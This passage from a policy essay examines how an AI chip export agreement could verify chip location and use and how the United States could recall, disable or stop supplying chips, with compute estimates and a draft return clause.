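from the server. Measurements from several servers narrow the area. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. This is enough to tell Jakarta from Shanghai, but not to identify a building.

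Nvidia already does some checks itself. On 30 November 2026, it said it would keep visiting customers' sites after shipment and would require non-American cloud companies that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Bloomberg described the announcement as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

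The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, but Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. By comparison, one estimate that Tavenner cites is that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. (Feldgoise warned that such estimates are very uncertain, because investigators see only the smuggling they detect.)

Critics think compulsory tracking could make chips less secure. The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* argues that a new communication path into a protected part of the chip would put customers' data at risk, and that the network of servers would be another target. These risks are a good reason to test a tracking system thoroughly before making it compulsory. They are less of an objection to physical inspection, which requires no change to the chip.

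#### Finding out what the chips are doing

A chip can stay where it should be and still serve the wrong customer. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Tim Scott cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

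Power readings would help a little. If each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, drew 1.5 kW, 10,000 busy chips would need about 15 MW. A site that declared 10,000 chips but drew 40 MW would need to explain the difference. But a data centre running a weapons simulation could draw much the same power as one running a chatbot.

Inspectors would therefore need workload records, which are the hardest evidence to confirm because the operator produces them. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. He expects a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. A chip agreement that left data centres running would be harder to verify, since inspectors would have to tell permitted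 work from forbidden work.

For now, an inspection clause could let inspectors count chips reliably and locate them roughly, but give them only incomplete information about how the chips are used. It would therefore support a right to consent to resale much better than a right to consent to training.

### Ways to take chips back

The United States has never formally used its nuclear right of return, and an unwilling partner could probably block a return by refusing to cooperate. A supplier has more options with chips than with reactors, because it can also disable the chips or let them become outdated.

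| Method | Who must cooperate | How fast it works | Main risks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical recall | The operator and its government | Weeks with a willing partner, perhaps never with an unwilling one | Disputes over sovereignty and compensation |
| Remote disabling | The chip designer, which must build in the function | Potentially minutes, if the chips are connected | A single flaw could affect chips everywhere, and buyers may not trust the supplier |
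| Expiring licences | The chip designer, and whoever issues renewals | When the current licence runs out | A failed renewal could stop an honest buyer's work |
| Withholding spares, software and new chips | American suppliers, and ideally their competitors | At once for new chips, gradually for old ones | Outdated software is less secure, and the buyer may turn to another supplier |

#### Physical recall

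Chips are much easier to ship than spent fuel. They need no shielded casks or years of cooling, and returned chips would still have buyers in the United States. At eight to a server, 10,000 chips would fill 1,250 servers.

The harder part is finding the chips and getting permission to take them. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, trade data and corporate data to trace restricted Nvidia chips to China. The routes included purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. A right of return in an agreement with, say, Malaysia would not help recover chips already in China. It would be most useful for a large, known cluster whose owner wanted to keep doing business with the United States.

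#### Remote disabling and expiring licences

Remote disabling would avoid the need for permission, but chipmakers strongly oppose it. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The company compares such a switch to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption device that gave the government access to users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the idea of a government backdoor damaged public confidence.

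Nvidia also says its processors are used in medical scanners and air-traffic systems. This argument is weaker, because an agreement could cover only large clusters of the most advanced chips. The security argument still applies to those clusters, because anyone who gained control of the switch could shut down many data centres at once, including those of American allies.

Buyers already worry about hidden switches. The Cyberspace Administration of China demanded documents about an alleged backdoor in Nvidia's H20 chip, which Nvidia denied existed, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. China may also have had commercial reasons, since it wants its companies to use Chinese chips, but an actual American switch would make such accusations much harder to answer.

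The best-known supporters of location checks disagree with chipmakers about tracking, but they also reject remote disabling. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says it agrees with Nvidia about backdoors, kill switches and spyware, and quotes a clause stating that the bill does not require them.

An expiring licence would let the chips run for, say, 30 days before they needed a new authorisation, so the supplier could stop them by not renewing it. The buyer would know the terms in advance. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* reports that mature methods can restrict where a chip runs, so conditional operation of some kind is technically plausible. The supplier would still have power over the buyer's data centre, and the renewal system would need protection from hackers and breakdowns.

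The main argument for accepting expiring chip licences is that they could replace broad export restrictions. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* warns that such restrictions weaken American companies and may push demand towards foreign technology. A buyer that would otherwise get no chips might prefer chips with an expiring licence, but one that can already get ordinary chips would have little reason to accept them.

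#### Withholding supplies

The United States can already legally block exports of new chips and much of the support for chips already exported. This requires no hidden function in the chips and no foreign official's permission, but it takes effect slowly. If 5 percent of a buyer's chips failed each year and the buyer could not replace them, it would still have 95 percent after one year.

The threat is more serious for a buyer that plans to expand, because it would miss the next generation of chips. As with reactor fuel, though, the supplier loses this leverage once it carries out the threat. The supplier should also be careful about withholding security updates, since a thief could use an unpatched flaw to steal a model that the United States would rather keep out of other hands.

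### A year's dispute over 10,000 chips

Suppose a partner expels American inspectors, the United States demands 10,000 B200s back, and the two governments argue for 12 months before the chips leave. At 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second each and the same 40 percent efficiency as before, a full year (about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) comes to

10,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations.

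Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024. The disputed chips could therefore do seven such training runs, finishing the first in about 49 days. Llama 3.1 is an old model, but leading developers seldom publish operation counts for newer ones. The same amount of computing would complete less than a third of a larger run of 10²⁷ operations.

Even a successful recall of the chips would not recover a model the partner had already trained on them. The agreement could require the partner to delete the model, but no inspector could confirm that every copy was gone. Recall would still limit how widely the partner could use the model, because running it for many users also takes chips.

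Delay matters less for plutonium than for chips, because plutonium's main isotope decays by only about 0.003 percent a year. If chips depreciated evenly over five years, they would lose 20 percent of their original value during a 12-month dispute. A partner could keep the chips for most of their useful life and then return them at little loss.

But a lower market value does not make old chips less dangerous. Egan's estimate that the computing power needed for a given ability halves every eight months means that, after a year, the same chips could reach that ability

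2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times as fast.

By the time the United States recovered the chips, they might be cheaper to replace than when the dispute began but more useful for a particular weapons-related task.

These figures support stopping the chips early rather than recalling them late. With a 30-day licence, 10,000 chips could perform at most about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations after a refused renewal, or 61 percent of the Llama run. A cluster of 35,000 chips could complete the whole run in 14 days, so larger clusters would need shorter licences. No licence period would prevent an operator from starting training before the dispute.

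### Triggers for a return clause

The nuclear triggers, a detonation and the end of IAEA safeguards, are events that other governments can usually confirm. Training a dangerous model produces nothing so visible, and two governments might disagree about whether a model was dangerous at all. A chip clause should therefore depend on inspection and possession:

> The United States may require the return of supplied accelerators, and may suspend their authorisation, if the partner:
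>
> (a) ends inspection under this agreement, or does not admit inspectors within 30 days of a written request;
>
> (b) cannot account, within 30 days of a count, for missing accelerators with a combined total processing performance above 12 million; or
>
> (c) seizes supplied accelerators from their authorised operator.

The first period is much shorter than the 120 days that BIS allows for an end-use check before it moves a company towards the Entity List. In 120 days, the 10,000 chips could perform about 9.3 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for more than two Llama runs.

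#### A disputed breach

Suppose inspectors cannot find 500 B200s, and the operator says it scrapped them after they failed. The clause would work only if the operator had to keep failed chips until an inspector had recorded them, because otherwise neither side could prove whether the missing chips had been scrapped.

Location signals would not reliably show which country a chip is in either. Singapore and the data centres in Johor, Malaysia, are so close together that a 20-mile margin of error could put a chip in the wrong country. An unexpected reading should therefore lead to an inspection visit rather than a demand for the chip's return.

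A chip agreement would also need someone to decide whether a trigger had occurred. The US nuclear agreement with India has no arbitrator, which makes stalling easy. Microsoft's contract with G42 provides for arbitration, and a chip agreement could similarly give a technical panel 30 days to rule. The United States could suspend new deliveries in the meantime.

#### A change of government

If a hostile government came to power but admitted inspectors and did not interfere with the operator, none of the triggers would apply. Few governments would sign a clause that covered any unwelcome change of government, because it would in effect let the United States punish a country for an election result. Shorter licences and smaller deliveries are better protection against political risk, because they limit what a new government inherits.

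The third trigger would cover a new government that took over a private data centre for its army. It would do little in Saudi Arabia, because the state already owns the AI company Humain and would not need to seize its data centres. An agreement with Saudi Arabia would need a separate promise of civilian use, which inspectors could only partly verify from workload records.

#### A seller in bad faith

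The United States could also abuse the clause, for example by inventing a breach to win a trade concession. Buyers have some reason to be suspicious. Reuters reported in 2025 that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some chip shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Secret trackers may be reasonable for catching smugglers, but a partner that had agreed to open inspection would probably object to them.

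With physical recall, the buyer keeps using the chips while the governments argue, so it benefits from delay. Remote disabling gives that advantage to the seller, because the buyer loses its data centre before the dispute is settled, even if the accusation is false. A fixed licence period is fairer if the panel must rule before it ends and the United States must renew the licence whenever the panel finds no breach.

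The agreement could set compensation at the chips' value on the day the United States demands their return, minus rent for any time they kept running. Without the deduction, a partner could use the chips for another year and still be paid in full. Using their value on the day of removal instead would make a buyer that had switched them off as asked bear the loss in value while they sat idle. If the panel found no breach, the United States would have to resume deliveries and pay for the data centre's lost time.
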